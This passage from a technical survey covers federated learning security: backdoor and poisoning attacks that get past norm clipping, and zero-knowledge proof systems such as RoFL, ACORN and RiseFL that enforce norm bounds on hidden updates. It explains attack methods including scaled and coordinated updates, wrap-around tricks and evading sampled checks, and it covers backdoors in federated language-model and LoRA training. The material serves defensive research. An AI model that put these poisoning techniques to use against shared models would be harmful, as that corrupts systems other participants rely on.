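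Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect that small changes can plant backdoors. It concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs with slight alterations that make a model misclassify them. Suppose an alteration of length at most ε is enough to produce the attacker's chosen label for each of N rare inputs. Under a condition on one layer of the network, changing that layer's weights can then produce the same labels for the unaltered inputs, and the size of the change is at most

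ε · √N / ρ

where ρ is smaller when the layer responds similarly to different examples. For ε = 0.1, N = 25 and ρ = 2, this gives 0.25. The theorem measures size by the operator norm, which can be smaller than the Euclidean length that a norm proof limits. Its condition is also demanding, because the layer needs at least as many neurons as there are clean and target examples together. The theorem therefore makes small backdoors plausible in practical networks but doesn't prove that they exist there.

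### How many devices an attacker needs

The main argument that norm bounds are enough is that real attackers control too few devices to defeat them. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue that earlier research greatly overestimated attackers. Many studies let attackers control 25% of clients, which would mean 250 million phones for a keyboard app with a billion installations. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic limits at 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into each device.

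Their experiments cover untargeted attacks on three datasets. The strongest model-poisoning attack trains the model to do worse, then scales the resulting update to the norm bound. Even with 1% of clients compromised, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point under a norm bound. Robust aggregation rules that need more computation did no better at that level. Without an attack, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 86.6% with or without the bound, compared with 84.2% for the median. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients compromised, accuracy under the norm bound fell by up to 5 points while two other robust rules were unaffected, which suggests that small harmful updates can accumulate in untargeted attacks too.

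These results do not cover backdoors. Sun and colleagues tested backdoors and found that the attacks become less successful when fewer than 1% of clients are malicious. However, their attacker wanted the model to misread 7s by particular writers, and they deliberately gave honest clients correctly labelled examples of the same kind. They also warned that an attacker who plans over several rounds might do better than theirs. Wang and colleagues then developed such attacks, with rare targets and the attacker controlling 0.5% to 1% of clients.

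Lycklama and colleagues reconcile the two sides by distinguishing between types of target. They accept that persistent attacks on rare inputs defeat norm bounds, but argue that an attacker would need to control more than 1% of all clients to take part often enough. In large deployments, that means hundreds of thousands of devices.

This threshold may be too reassuring. Wang and colleagues varied how often the attacker took part, down to once every 100 rounds. Less frequent attacks worked more slowly, but the backdoor still took hold if training went on long enough. An attacker with 0.01% of 10 million phones would also appear about once every 100 rounds if the server picked 100 phones at a time. The comparison is inexact because three of the five tasks in *Attack of the Tails* had only 10 clients per round. At that size, one attack every 100 rounds is 0.1% of all updates, ten times the phone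 attacker's share. It is uncertain whether a backdoor survives at the lower share within the 500 to 10,000 rounds of typical training.

The cost of devices doesn't settle the question either. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a phone an attacker could modify costs about $25, so 1,000 phones would cost $25,000. The attacker would also have to avoid detection and keep its software compatible with the app. Shejwalkar and colleagues reasonably ask why someone with such resources wouldn't turn to bank fraud instead. They also assume that the operator can keep out fake accounts, which an attacker could use to add clients without buying more phones.

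The argument that attackers make up too small a share of the clients doesn't hold when the clients are organisations. One hospital out of 20 is 5% of the clients, and it takes part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely in this setting because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. If that is right, the protection comes mainly from the contracts, and the norm bound adds little against a participant willing to break them.

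### Newer attacks on norm bounds

Dao and colleagues compared many attacks under the same conditions. The attacker controlled 10% of the clients, and the server picked clients at random. In the persistent attacks, malicious clients poisoned every update they sent during a 300-round period. The table shows how often the backdoor worked without a defence and with norm clipping. FEMNIST is another collection of handwriting divided by writer.

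| Attack | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, clipping | FEMNIST, no defence | FEMNIST, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round, scaled updates | 99.4% | 0.0% | 87.6% | 0.5% |
| Fixed pixel pattern | 58.2% | 48.9% | 65.2% | 66.9% |
| Pattern split among attackers | 37.8% | 9.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Rare inputs | 46.6% | 46.8% | 91.6% | 93.8% |
| Optimised trigger (A3FL) | 96.9% | 90.0% | 60.1% | 64.7% |
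| Optimised trigger (IBA) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.6% | 98.0% |

Clipping eliminates the one-round attack, as the earlier studies found, but barely affects most of the persistent ones. The two optimised attacks use the current model to find a trigger it already responds to. On CIFAR-10, such triggers worked up to 60% of the time before the attacker had poisoned anything, so no limit on updates can prevent that part of the attack.

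Sun and colleagues concluded that clipping considerably limits known backdoor attacks. The BackFed results show that this is not true in general, although it still holds for the boosted updates that Sun and colleagues tested. The results are consistent with the pixel-pattern test in RoFL. They do not affect the findings on untargeted attacks, and the experiments assume a share of compromised clients a thousand times larger than Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning.

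Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Hammer and Anvil* that one malicious client out of 20 can plant a backdoor despite a norm bound, which limits the length of each update. The client scaled its update to exactly the permitted length, and the backdoor worked on 90.5% of CIFAR-10 targets, compared with 99.6% without a defence. They report that one such client defeats any bound loose enough to leave a useful model. Their attacker has full knowledge of the honest updates, but the scaling step uses only the bound, which every client knows.

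This conflicts with RoFL, where a bound stopped the backdoor on CIFAR-10 even when 5% of the clients were malicious. The type of backdoor may explain the difference, since RoFL's test used ordinary images of green cars with no added trigger. If so, the claim that a well-chosen bound stops a lone persistent attacker applies only to targets that also appear in honest clients' data.

Fenaux and colleagues recommend adding a second defence after aggregation, in which the server trains the global model further on a small set of clean data. This removes weak backdoors, while rules that limit or reject unusual updates keep out strong ones. In principle, the extra training can be used with hidden updates, because the server needs only the finished global model for it. However, the three combinations that withstood every attack in their tests also compare clients' updates with each other, which the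 server can't do when secure aggregation hides them.

Attackers who cooperate create another difficulty. *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) examines backdoors that several clients plant together. Adding attackers increased success in every configuration measured, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. In one setting, one attacker submitting four poisoned updates came within 6.1 points of four attackers. This suggests that the total number of malicious updates matters more than the number of clients sending them, at least for the image patches tested.

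Malicious clients can also cooperate to shorten each of their updates without changing the sum, as in an attack Lian and colleagues describe. For example, the updates (3, 4) and (3, −4) both have length 5 and add up to (6, 0). If both attackers send (3, 0) instead, the sum is the same but each update has length 3, so they pass a bound of 4 that would have excluded the originals.

Several studies combine clipping with random noise, which creates another risk when clients add the noise themselves. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes malicious clients that add coordinated noise to their updates. The noise disguises each update but cancels in the sum, much like the masks in secure aggregation. The attack succeeded 90.3% of the time on average against six defences. Those defences look for suspicious updates, and the clipping applied to the gradients of single examples,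 so the study did not test a norm bound on whole updates.

Client-side noise would nevertheless make such a bound harder to set. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of a million coordinates has a length of about 10. The bound has to allow for this noise, and a malicious client can use the allowance for a harmful update instead. The bound doesn't need this allowance when the server adds the noise after aggregation, as in the defence that Sun and colleagues tested.

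### Language models and adapters

Even in early experiments, norm bounds protected text models less than image models. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the approach of Sun and colleagues on several datasets. A bound reduced backdoor accuracy from 90% to 26% on CIFAR-10 images, but left it at 60% to 70% in three tasks on Reddit comments and at about 43% when the task was to classify the sentiment of tweets.

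There is little direct evidence for large language models. *FedGraph* (2026), which proposes a different defence, says norm clipping and other common defences are much less effective on these models because they have so many parameters and the attacks are more sophisticated. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) cites work by Zhao and colleagues on training models to follow instructions. Poisoned examples made up less than 10% of the training data and were spread across honest clients, yet the backdoors worked more than 85% of the time and existing federated defences failed to detect them. A norm bound is unlikely to help here, because every client follows the training procedure and none has to send an unusually large update.

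Federated training of language models often updates only an adapter, a small set of parameters added to the original model. In the common LoRA method, the adapter consists of two small matrices, and their product is the change to the model's weights. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (2026) points out that federated systems usually process the two matrices separately and don't check the product.

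When a client updates two matrices that are multiplied together, the same norm bound can permit a small or large change to the model, depending on the matrices' current values. Suppose each matrix is a single number and a client may change each number by at most 1. If both start at 1, the product can rise from 1 to 4. If both start at 10, it can rise from 100 to 121, a change seven times as large.

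Averaging the matrices separately can also produce a large change to the model, even if each client proves that its own product is small. If one client submits the pair (4, 0) and another submits (0, 4), each client's product is 0, so neither would change the model on its own. But the server averages the first numbers and the second numbers separately, getting 2 each time, and the product of these averages is 4.

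## Proving a norm bound on a hidden update

Under secure aggregation, the server never sees individual updates, so it cannot check their norms, and a dishonest client can ignore the bound. Lycklama and colleagues designed RoFL to enforce the bound with zero-knowledge proofs. RoFL keeps the key exchange and dropout handling of secure aggregation but changes how clients encode their masked updates, so that they can attach proofs of an L-infinity or L2 bound. The updates stay private even if a malicious server colludes with some clients, but the norm bound holds only if the server runs the checks honestly.

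### Masks that do not cancel

A client that proves its update is small can still corrupt the sum if nobody checks its mask. In the earlier example with three clients, B holds 3 and its masks are −40 and +18, so it should send 81 (modulo 100). Suppose B sends 38 instead. That value could come from an update of 60 with the correct masks (60 − 22) or from an update of 3 with a wrong mask of 35 (3 + 35). B could therefore truthfully prove that its update is 3 and still raise the total from 17 to 74.

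Ordinary secure aggregation has no defence against this. It keeps the updates private but does not guarantee a correct sum when clients misbehave.

One remedy is for each client to prove that it generated its masks as the protocol prescribes. The proof would have to cover the key agreements with other clients and many runs of the pseudorandom generator, which Lycklama and colleagues think would take too much computation to be practical. *zPROBE* (2022), another system for checking hidden updates, has clients prove that they expanded their seeds into the right masks, but only for a chosen set of coordinates.

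RoFL requires only that the masks add up to the total that the server removes at the end, which is a weaker condition but still sufficient. For example, if A's mask is 57 too high and B's is 57 too low, the sum is still correct.

### Putting the mask into a commitment

In RoFL, each client rounds every coordinate of its update to a whole number x. It then combines x with the mask r for that coordinate and sends two group elements:

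C = gˣ · hʳ and M = gʳ

C and M together form an ElGamal commitment. C alone is a Pedersen commitment with the mask as its randomness. M lets the server check the masks without learning them. The client can't send r itself, because the server could then remove the mask from C and find x.

The toy group from the background section (remainders after division by 23, with g = 2 and h = 3) shows how the server uses these values. Exponents in this group wrap around at 11 because 2¹¹ and 3¹¹ both leave a remainder of 1.

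| Client | Update x | Mask r | C | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| B | 1 | 10 | 16 | 12 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 12 | 9 |
| Combined | 6 | 19, wraps to 8 | 16 | 3 |

The server multiplies the values in each of the last two columns to get 16 and 3. As in ordinary secure aggregation, the clients then send shares that let the server compute the total mask, which is 8. The server now takes three steps:

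1. **Check the masks.** It computes g⁸ = 256, which leaves a remainder of 3. This matches the product of the M values, so the masks add up correctly.
2. **Remove the masks.** It divides 16 by h⁸, which leaves a remainder of 6. The result is 18, because 6 · 18 = 108 leaves 16.
3. **Find the sum.** It looks for the power of 2 that leaves 18. This is 2⁶, so the sum of the updates is 6.

If B had used the mask 2 instead of 10, the product of the M values would have been 1. The server would have noticed the mismatch, aborted the round and continued with a different set of clients. The server cannot tell from the mismatch which client caused it, so one malicious client can spoil a round. *Armadillo* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2025) later addressed this weakness with a system in which malicious clients, if their number is limited, can affect the result only by misreporting their inputs within the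 permitted range.

The third step requires a discrete logarithm, which the server can compute because the sum is small. If 48 clients each submit an 8-bit number, the sum is at most 12,240. The server can look it up in a table of powers of g. For a 32-bit sum, standard methods need roughly 2¹⁶ steps, compared with about 2¹²⁶ for an arbitrary exponent in the group that RoFL uses. Lycklama and colleagues report that the server took 0.39 seconds to recover the sums for 262,000 coordinates.

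A client could still cheat by using the correct mask in M and a different one in C, so it has to prove that both contain the same r. The proof extends the four-step protocol from the background section, in which the client answers the challenge e with z = b + e·r. The client also sends T₂ = gᵇ at the start, and the server also checks that gᶻ = T₂ · Mᵉ at the end. The same z must satisfy both this equation and the original one, which is possible only if C and M contain the same mask.

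With M added, the commitment is no longer perfectly hiding, because M determines r and only one x fits the pair. The client cannot change x however much computing power it has, but anyone who could compute discrete logarithms could recover x. This reduces privacy little in practice, because the clients already agree on their masks through a Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which the same attacker could break.

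### Limiting the largest coordinate

An L-infinity bound is the simpler of the two to prove, because each coordinate can be checked separately. The client shows that every coordinate lies between −B and B, shifting the range as described earlier so that it starts at 0. In tests by Lycklama and colleagues, bounds of 0.01 on Federated-MNIST and 0.05 on CIFAR-10 stopped backdoors on common inputs without slowing training. Some coordinates in honest clients' updates exceed such a bound (0.87% in one digit update), so those clients have to clip them before committing.

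RoFL rounds coordinates to 8-bit or 16-bit integers to keep the range proofs short. It rounds at random. For example, 2.3 becomes 2 with 70% probability and 3 with 30% probability, so the errors tend to average out over many clients. The rounding reduced accuracy by at most one percentage point in the tests.

A model with 262,144 parameters needs 262,144 range proofs, which Bulletproofs can combine into one proof. For example, if two coordinates are 5 and 3 and the permitted range is 0 to 7, the client writes their binary digits in one row, lowest first, as 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0. It must then prove that every entry is 0 or 1 and that the digits match the committed numbers.

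An entry a is 0 or 1 exactly when a·(a − 1) = 0. Instead of having the client prove this for each entry, the server draws a random number u and the client proves one equation about the whole row:

Σᵢ uⁱ · aᵢ · (aᵢ − 1) = 0

If some entry were not 0 or 1, the left side would be a non-zero polynomial in u. Such a polynomial has no more roots than its degree, so the check would almost certainly fail for a random u from a very large range.

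A second random number, v, connects the digits to the commitments. The client proves that

v · (1 + 4) + v² · (1 + 2) = 5v + 3v²

The server can compute a commitment to the right side from the client's commitments, C₁ and C₂, as C₁^v · C₂^(v²). The different weights prevent errors from cancelling. Suppose a client committed to 9 and −1, both outside the range, and supplied the digits of 7 and 1. Both pairs add up to 8, but 9v − v² equals 7v + v² only if v is 0 or 1.

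Bünz and colleagues merge all these conditions into one inner product, which the client then proves by the repeated folding described earlier. For d coordinates of b bits each, the combined proof contains

2 · (log₂ b + log₂ d) + 4

group elements and five ordinary numbers. With 262,144 coordinates of 8 bits, that is 51 elements, or about 1.6 KB. Separate range proofs would take about 126 MB. The client's whole message still grows in proportion to the model, because it also contains C, M and the proof that they share a mask for every coordinate.

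### Limiting the length

An L-infinity bound also limits an update's length, but only loosely. If each of d coordinates is at most B in magnitude, the length can be as large as B·√d. For the digit network with 44,426 parameters, a limit of 0.01 per coordinate allows a length of 2.1, about twice the L2 bound that stopped a persistent attacker in the RoFL experiments. Guaranteeing a length of at most 1.0 this way would require a limit of about 0.0047 per coordinate, which would exclude an honest update that changes only one parameter, by 0.1.

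To prove an L2 bound directly, the client has to show that the squares of its coordinates add up to less than B². For each coordinate, it sends an additional Pedersen commitment to the square, with new randomness s:

S = g^(x²) · hˢ

The client must then prove that S really contains the square of the number in C. For this, Lycklama and colleagues use the fact that S can also be written as

S = Cˣ · h^(s − x·r)

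Raising C = gˣ · hʳ to the power x gives g^(x²) · h^(x·r). This differs from S, the commitment to x², only by a power of h, so S is also a commitment to x with C in place of g. The client proves that both commitments contain the same x by giving one answer that satisfies two equations, as it did for the masks.

In the toy group, client A has x = 2, r = 4 and C = 2. With s = 10, the commitment to its square is 2⁴ · 3¹⁰, which leaves a remainder of 13. The other formula gives C² · h^(10 − 8) = 4 · 9 = 36, which also leaves 13.

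The server multiplies all the S values to get a commitment to the sum of the squares. The client then needs only one more range proof, showing that this sum lies between 0 and B² − 1. For an update of (3, 4), the sum is 9 + 16 = 25, so the update passes a bound of 6 but not a bound of 5.

### The wrap-around attack

The proof above has a gap. Arithmetic on committed numbers wraps around at q, the size of the group, so a sum of squares that is far too large can look small.

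Suppose q is 101 and the bound is 5, so the sum of the squares must be below 25. If a client submits (10, 1), the true sum is 100 + 1 = 101, which wraps to 0. The update is about twice as long as permitted, but it would pass the range proof on the sum, just as a vector of zeros would.

RoFL closes the gap by also requiring a range proof for each coordinate, with the same bound B. This doesn't exclude any honest update, because a single coordinate of 5 or more breaks an L2 bound of 5. The vector (10, 1) now fails because its first coordinate is too large.

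Limiting the coordinates is enough only if q is large compared with the number of coordinates. The vector (4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 2, 1) passes every coordinate check for a bound of 5, but its squares also add up to 101. To rule out wrap-around for d coordinates, it is sufficient that

d · B² < q

The toy field is large enough for two coordinates, where the left side is 50, but too small for eight, where it is 200. Real groups satisfy the condition easily, since a million coordinates of up to 16 bits give a left side of about 2⁵², while q is above 2²⁵⁰. In one of the ACORN proofs, which adds four squares, Bell and colleagues explicitly require each of the four numbers to be below √q/4, which keeps the total below q/4.

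With groups of the size used in practice, a single attacker would block the aggregation rather than poison the model, even without coordinate checks. With 262,144 coordinates, the sum of squares can wrap around only if at least one coordinate is around 2¹¹⁷ or larger, and the server could not recover such a large number by discrete logarithm.

Two attackers could avoid this problem by putting a huge number and its negative in the same coordinate, so that the two cancel in the sum. Both numbers have the same square, and the attackers can choose it to offset the squares of everything else they submit. In the toy field, the squares of the coordinates add up to 404 for both (20, 2) and (20, −2), which wraps to 0, yet together the two updates add (40, 0) to the sum. The coordinate checks are therefore necessary in large groups too.

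### Why RoFL uses Bulletproofs

Lycklama and colleagues compared four combinations of encoding and proof system for proving an 8-bit L-infinity bound on a vector of 8,192 elements. They tested each on a cloud machine with 16 virtual processors. The alternative to ElGamal commitments was lattice encryption, which hides numbers by adding small random errors to equations.

| | ElGamal, Bulletproofs (RoFL) | ElGamal, Groth16 | Lattice, Groth16 | Lattice, Bulletproofs |
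|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client: proving | 5.5 s | 610 s | 208 s | 16,896 s |
| Server: verifying | 0.57 s | 0.01 s | 0.002 s | 1,141 s |
| Encoded vector | 524 KB | 524 KB | 664 KB | 664 KB |
| Proof | 1,050 KB | 0.19 KB | 0.19 KB | 2.0 KB |
| Trusted setup | none | 619 s | 212 s | none |

With the same ElGamal commitments, proving takes 111 times as long with Groth16 as with Bulletproofs. But with lattice encryption, proving takes more than four and a half hours with Bulletproofs and three and a half minutes with Groth16.

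RoFL is fast because it uses Bulletproofs, whose range proofs work directly on Pedersen commitments such as C. Groth16 can only prove statements about arithmetic circuits, so its circuit has to include the computation of the commitments. Each commitment requires raising group elements to large powers, which takes many additions and multiplications. Bulletproofs has the same difficulty with lattice encryption, where it also needs a general circuit.

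The choice benefits the client but burdens the server. The separate proofs that C and M share a mask make up almost all of RoFL's 1,050 KB. Even for this small vector, the server needs over half a second to verify each client's proof.

RoFL can hide part of the verification time by letting clients begin the next training round while the server checks the proofs from the last one. If a proof is invalid, the server abandons the new round and restores the earlier model.

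The server must finish checking the old proofs before it unmasks the new updates. Otherwise, a malicious client could replace the model with one designed to extract training data, and the other clients' updates would leak that data before the checks were finished. Overlapping the work in this way gave a 39% speedup on the larger CIFAR-10 network.

### Checking a random sample of coordinates

Range proofs account for most of the client's proving time, so for the L-infinity bound, RoFL lets the client prove the range of only a random sample of coordinates. The client first sends commitments to all its coordinates, and the server then picks the sample. The client can't correct the sampled coordinates because it has already committed to them.

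If k of the d coordinates break the bound and the server checks n of them, the probability that it misses every violation is

(ways to choose n from the d − k valid coordinates) / (ways to choose n from all d)

The table applies this formula to 262,144 coordinates, of which the server checks 3,700, or 1.4%.

| Coordinates that break the bound | Probability that the server misses them all |
|---|---|
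| 1 | 98.6% |
| 10 | 87% |
| 100 | 24% |
| 500 | 0.08% |
| 1,311 (0.5%) | just under 10⁻⁸ |

RoFL's settings correspond to the last row. Lycklama and colleagues assume that an effective attack must break the bound in at least 0.5% of the coordinates, and they accept a miss probability of 10⁻⁸. For a model of this size, the shortcut reduced proving time on a strong machine from 154 seconds to 9.

The server has to choose the sample itself. If the client derived the sample from a hash of its commitments, as in Fiat–Shamir, it could keep making small changes to its update until the sample missed every violation. With a miss probability of 10⁻⁸, this would take about a hundred million attempts, which a computer can manage.

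The 0.5% assumption is based on experiments with backdoors on common inputs. In a one-round attack on the digit model, Lycklama and colleagues found that 81.8% of the malicious update's coordinates were outside the bound. When the attacker took part in every round, the share was always above 47%.

They then tested an attacker who tries to evade the sampling. The attacker crafts a malicious update as usual, scales up only the largest coordinates and clips the rest to the bound. On CIFAR-10, the attack always worked when the attacker scaled at least 10% of the coordinates, but it worked less than half the time at 5% and never at 2% or below. On the digits, the attacker could succeed by scaling fewer coordinates, but still needed more than 2%.

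Bell and colleagues criticize zPROBE for checking only a random subset of entries in its experiments, which it does because proving the masks is so resource-intensive. They accept that sampling catches updates in which an appreciable share of entries break the bound. But they consider this insufficient for federated learning, because an attacker can corrupt a model by changing one or a few entries by a large amount.

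The objection applies equally to RoFL's shortcut, and Lycklama and colleagues had already considered it. They concede that they cannot exclude an attack that changes very few parameters, or even one, but argue that it would have to be "incredibly sophisticated" because the attacker would be far more constrained than in existing attacks.

This answer is more convincing for backdoors than for sabotage. An attacker can easily ruin a model through one parameter. For example, greatly increasing the bias of the output neuron for "bird" makes the network label every image a bird. The server would probably notice, however, because accuracy would collapse and the sum would look suspicious. If 40 clients all respect a bound of B, no coordinate of their sum can exceed 40·B. But an attacker can submit almost 40·B in one coordinate and stay below that limit if the honest values there are near zero. This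 moves the average by almost B, about 40 times as much as the bound is supposed to allow.

For backdoors, the experiments support the 0.5% assumption only against the attacks tested. The evasive attacker started from an ordinary malicious update and then chose which coordinates to scale. An attacker who trained the backdoor to fit into a few parameters from the start might need to change far fewer. Repeating such an attack would be risky, since a client that breaks the bound in one coordinate every round has about a 50% chance of being caught within 49 rounds, but an attack that needs only one round would usually escape detection.

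The shortcut does not work for an L2 bound, where the coordinate checks also prevent wrap-around. A single unchecked coordinate can make the sum of squares wrap around to a small number. An attacker could submit almost any update, use that coordinate to hide the excess length, and escape detection 98.6% of the time.

For L2 bounds, Lycklama and colleagues instead reduce the number of coordinates. Clients train a shorter vector, and a fixed matrix converts it into a change to the full model. The matrix preserves length, so a bound on the short vector also limits the full change. For the larger CIFAR-10 network, this reduced the number of coordinates from 273,000 to 40,000, but accuracy fell from 85% to 82%.

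## Shorter and cheaper norm proofs

A RoFL client sends 192 bytes for each one-byte coordinate: 64 for C and M together, and 128 for a proof that they share a mask. Bell and colleagues put the total for about 262,000 coordinates at 51 MB, 48 times the size of the unprotected update. Even a single 32-byte commitment per coordinate would take over 33 MB for a model with a million parameters. Their system, ACORN, avoids this overhead by committing to the whole update at once.

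### One commitment for the whole update

In ACORN, the client masks its update as in ordinary secure aggregation and sends a vector commitment to the update (see the background section). This commitment takes 256 bits regardless of how many coordinates the update has. The client also commits to its masks with a second vector commitment. The server obtains the sum of the updates by subtracting the total mask, so it does not have to compute discrete logarithms, as it does in RoFL.

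The masked values must use the same modular arithmetic as the commitments, with a modulus of about 252 bits. Sending one 16-bit coordinate per value would waste most of the space, so clients pack several coordinates into each value. For example, with two decimal digits per coordinate, one client packs (5, 3) as 5 + 3 · 100 = 305, and another packs (2, 6) as 602. The server adds these to get 907 and reads off the coordinate sums, 7 and 9.

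Each coordinate needs enough room for the sum over all clients. With 500 clients and 16-bit coordinates, each one needs 25 bits, so ten coordinates fit into one number. A client whose update has a million coordinates then sends about 3.4 MB.

Packing works only if every coordinate is in range. If a client packs (250, 3), the result is 550, which unpacks as (50, 5) because the extra 200 carries into the next coordinate. ACORN clients therefore prove that every coordinate is in range, even when the main goal is to limit the update's length.

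The client must also prove that the masked numbers match the two commitments. Packing uses only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers, so one linear equation is enough. The client forms it by combining the equations for all the coordinates with random weights, as RoFL does for binary digits.

### Range proofs from sums of squares

RoFL splits each coordinate into binary digits, so a 16-bit coordinate adds 16 entries to the proof. ACORN uses four numbers per coordinate, however many bits the coordinate has.

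Suppose x must lie between 0 and 7. A whole number is in this range exactly when x · (7 − x) is not negative. The client multiplies this product by 4 and adds 1, which gives a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Every positive number of this kind is a sum of three squares, so the client can find u, v and w such that

4 · x · (7 − x) + 1 = u² + v² + w²

For x = 5, the left side is 41, which equals 6² + 2² + 1². For x = 9, it is −71, and no sum of squares is negative. Bell and colleagues rearrange the equation so that x also appears only inside a square:

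(2x − 7)² + u² + v² + w² = 50

With x = 5, this is 9 + 36 + 4 + 1.

Wrap-around would again let a client cheat. If arithmetic wraps at 101, a client with x = 11 can choose 5, 2 and 1 as the other three numbers. The squares add up to 121 + 25 + 4 + 1 = 151, which wraps to 50. The client must therefore also prove that its four numbers are too small for the sum of their squares to wrap.

The range proof depends on a second range proof, but the second limit can be very loose. In the group that ACORN uses, the four numbers can be as large as about 2¹²³ without risk of wrap-around, while an honest client's numbers have about 16 bits.

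### A loose limit from random projections

ACORN proves the loose limit with a technique by the cryptographers Craig Gentry, Shai Halevi and Vadim Lyubashevsky. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou (2026), in *TAPAS*, a system for secure aggregation with two servers, describe the steps:

1. The client commits to its numbers and to a set of random masks, for example 128 of them.
2. The server draws 128 random projections. Each projection multiplies every number by 0 (with probability 1/2), 1 or −1 (1/4 each) and adds up the results.
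3. The client adds one mask to each projection and sends the 128 totals.
4. The server checks that every total is small, and the client proves that it calculated the totals correctly.

As in Fiat–Shamir, the client can compute the random choices from a hash instead of waiting for the server.

If one of the client's numbers is enormous, its random multiplier in each total has at least a 50% chance of making that total large, whatever the other terms add up to. The probability that all 128 totals are small is therefore at most 2⁻¹²⁸.

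The masks have to hide the projections completely. Suppose a projection is 3 and its mask is a random number from −100 to 100. A total of 103 would reveal that the projection is at least 3. The client therefore uses rejection sampling, which means it discards any total outside −90 to 90 and starts again with new masks. All projections between −10 and 10 then produce each permitted total equally often, so the total doesn't reveal which of them was masked.

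The resulting limit is very loose because the masks are so much larger than the projections. For n numbers, it is at least 2,500 · √n times the honest maximum. A million coordinates produce about four million numbers, so the limit is roughly five million times the honest maximum, which would be useless as a defence against poisoning. But it keeps the four numbers below about 2³⁹, far too small for wrap-around, so the equation with squares enforces the range exactly.

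### Reducing everything to one equation

The client now has one quadratic equation for each coordinate, and the equation for the projections. A randomly weighted sum combines the quadratic equations into one. Bulletproofs can prove this equation as an inner product of two committed vectors, but the inner product gives squares only if both vectors contain the same numbers.

The client therefore commits to its numbers twice, using different public group elements. A dishonest client might put a in one commitment and a different number a′ in the other. To prevent this, the proof uses a random number s, chosen after the client has committed, and multiplies a + s by a′ − s:

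(a + s) · (a′ − s) = a · a′ + s · (a′ − a) − s²

If a and a′ are equal, the middle term disappears and the result is a² − s². The verifier knows s² and can remove it. If a and a′ differ, the middle term changes unpredictably with s, and the check almost certainly fails.

Adding the equation for the projections, multiplied by a last random weight, leaves a single inner product. The client proves it by the folding method described earlier. For a million coordinates, the proof contains about 50 group elements, or 1.6 KB.

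Proving an L2 bound B takes four more numbers in total, regardless of the model's size. The client shows that B² minus the sum of the squared coordinates is a sum of four squares, which is possible for every non-negative whole number. For the update (3, 4) and a bound of 6, the difference is 36 − 25 = 11 = 3² + 1² + 1² + 0². For a bound of 4, the difference is −9, so no proof exists. Here too, a loose limit from random projections rules out wrap-around.

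### Proving the masks together

Each client has shown that its masked update matches its committed masks, but the masks could still be wrong. In ACORN-detect, the basic version of the system, the clients jointly prove that their committed masks add up to the total the server removes.

The toy group from the background section illustrates this. It uses remainders after division by 23, with g = 2, h = 3, and exponents that wrap at 11. Each client commits to its mask as g^mask · hʳ.

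| Client | Mask | Randomness r | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 16 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| Combined | 19, wraps to 8 | 6 | 2 |

The server learns the total mask, 8, during secure aggregation. It divides the combined commitment by g⁸, which is 3, and gets 16. If the masks are correct, no power of g remains in this result, and indeed 16 is h⁶. The clients only have to prove that together they know the exponent 6:

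1. Each client draws a random k and sends hᵏ.
2. The server sends every client the same challenge e.
3. Each client answers with t = k + e · r.
4. The server adds up the answers and checks that h raised to this sum equals 16ᵉ times the product of the hᵏ values.

If B had committed to a wrong mask, a power of g would remain after the division. To pass the check, the clients would need to know which power of h equals g, and finding that power is infeasible in a real group.

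In practice, a client's mask is a long vector, but the commitment is still a single group element.

The clients cannot use Fiat–Shamir here, because each would have to hash the messages of all the others, and distributing those messages would take too much bandwidth. Instead, the server commits to its challenge before the clients send their hᵏ values, so a malicious server cannot adapt the challenge to those values. The messages travel with those of the secure aggregation protocol, so they add no communication rounds.

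If the masks do not add up, the server aborts. It knows that someone used a wrong mask but cannot tell who, as *WhiteCloak* (Lu, Cui and Lu, 2026) points out. Bell and colleagues also propose ACORN-robust, which is designed to exclude the clients responsible.

### Estimating the length from random projections

ACORN still has to process several numbers for every coordinate. *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposes RiseFL, which instead estimates the update's length from about a thousand random projections.

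Unlike ACORN's projections, these use multipliers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each result is therefore also normally distributed, with a variance equal to the squared length of the update. For example, the update (3, 4) has a squared length of 25. The multipliers (0.5, −1.2) give 1.5 − 4.8 = −3.3, and the multipliers (1.1, 0.9) give 6.9. The squares of these results are 10.9 and 47.6. Individual squares vary widely, but their average over many projections approaches 25.

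The order of events matters, because a client that knew the projections in advance could design a long update for which they all happened to be small. RiseFL therefore proceeds as follows:

1. The client commits to each coordinate u as gᵘ · wʳ. Every coordinate has its own public element w, but the client uses the same secret r for all of them. It also sends gʳ.
2. The server broadcasts a random number.
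3. The server and clients hash this number together with all the clients' public keys. They use the hash as a seed to generate the same k lists of multipliers.
4. The client commits to the k projections of its update and proves that the sum of their squares is below a threshold.

The hash also stops the server from choosing multipliers that would expose private data. If the server could use 1 for the first coordinate and 0 for the others in every projection, the check would reveal the approximate size of that coordinate.

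In step 4, the client uses its original commitments to show that the committed projections are correct. The server can raise each original commitment to the corresponding multiplier and multiply the results to get a commitment to the projection. The client then proves that each projection is small enough to square without wrap-around, that a further set of commitments contains the squares, and that the sum of the squares is within the threshold. For a million coordinates and k = 1,000, the client needs about a thousand range proofs instead of a million.

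Communication is still a bottleneck in RiseFL because the client sends a 32-byte commitment for every coordinate. ACORN fits ten coordinates into the same space.

### How far an attacker can exceed the bound

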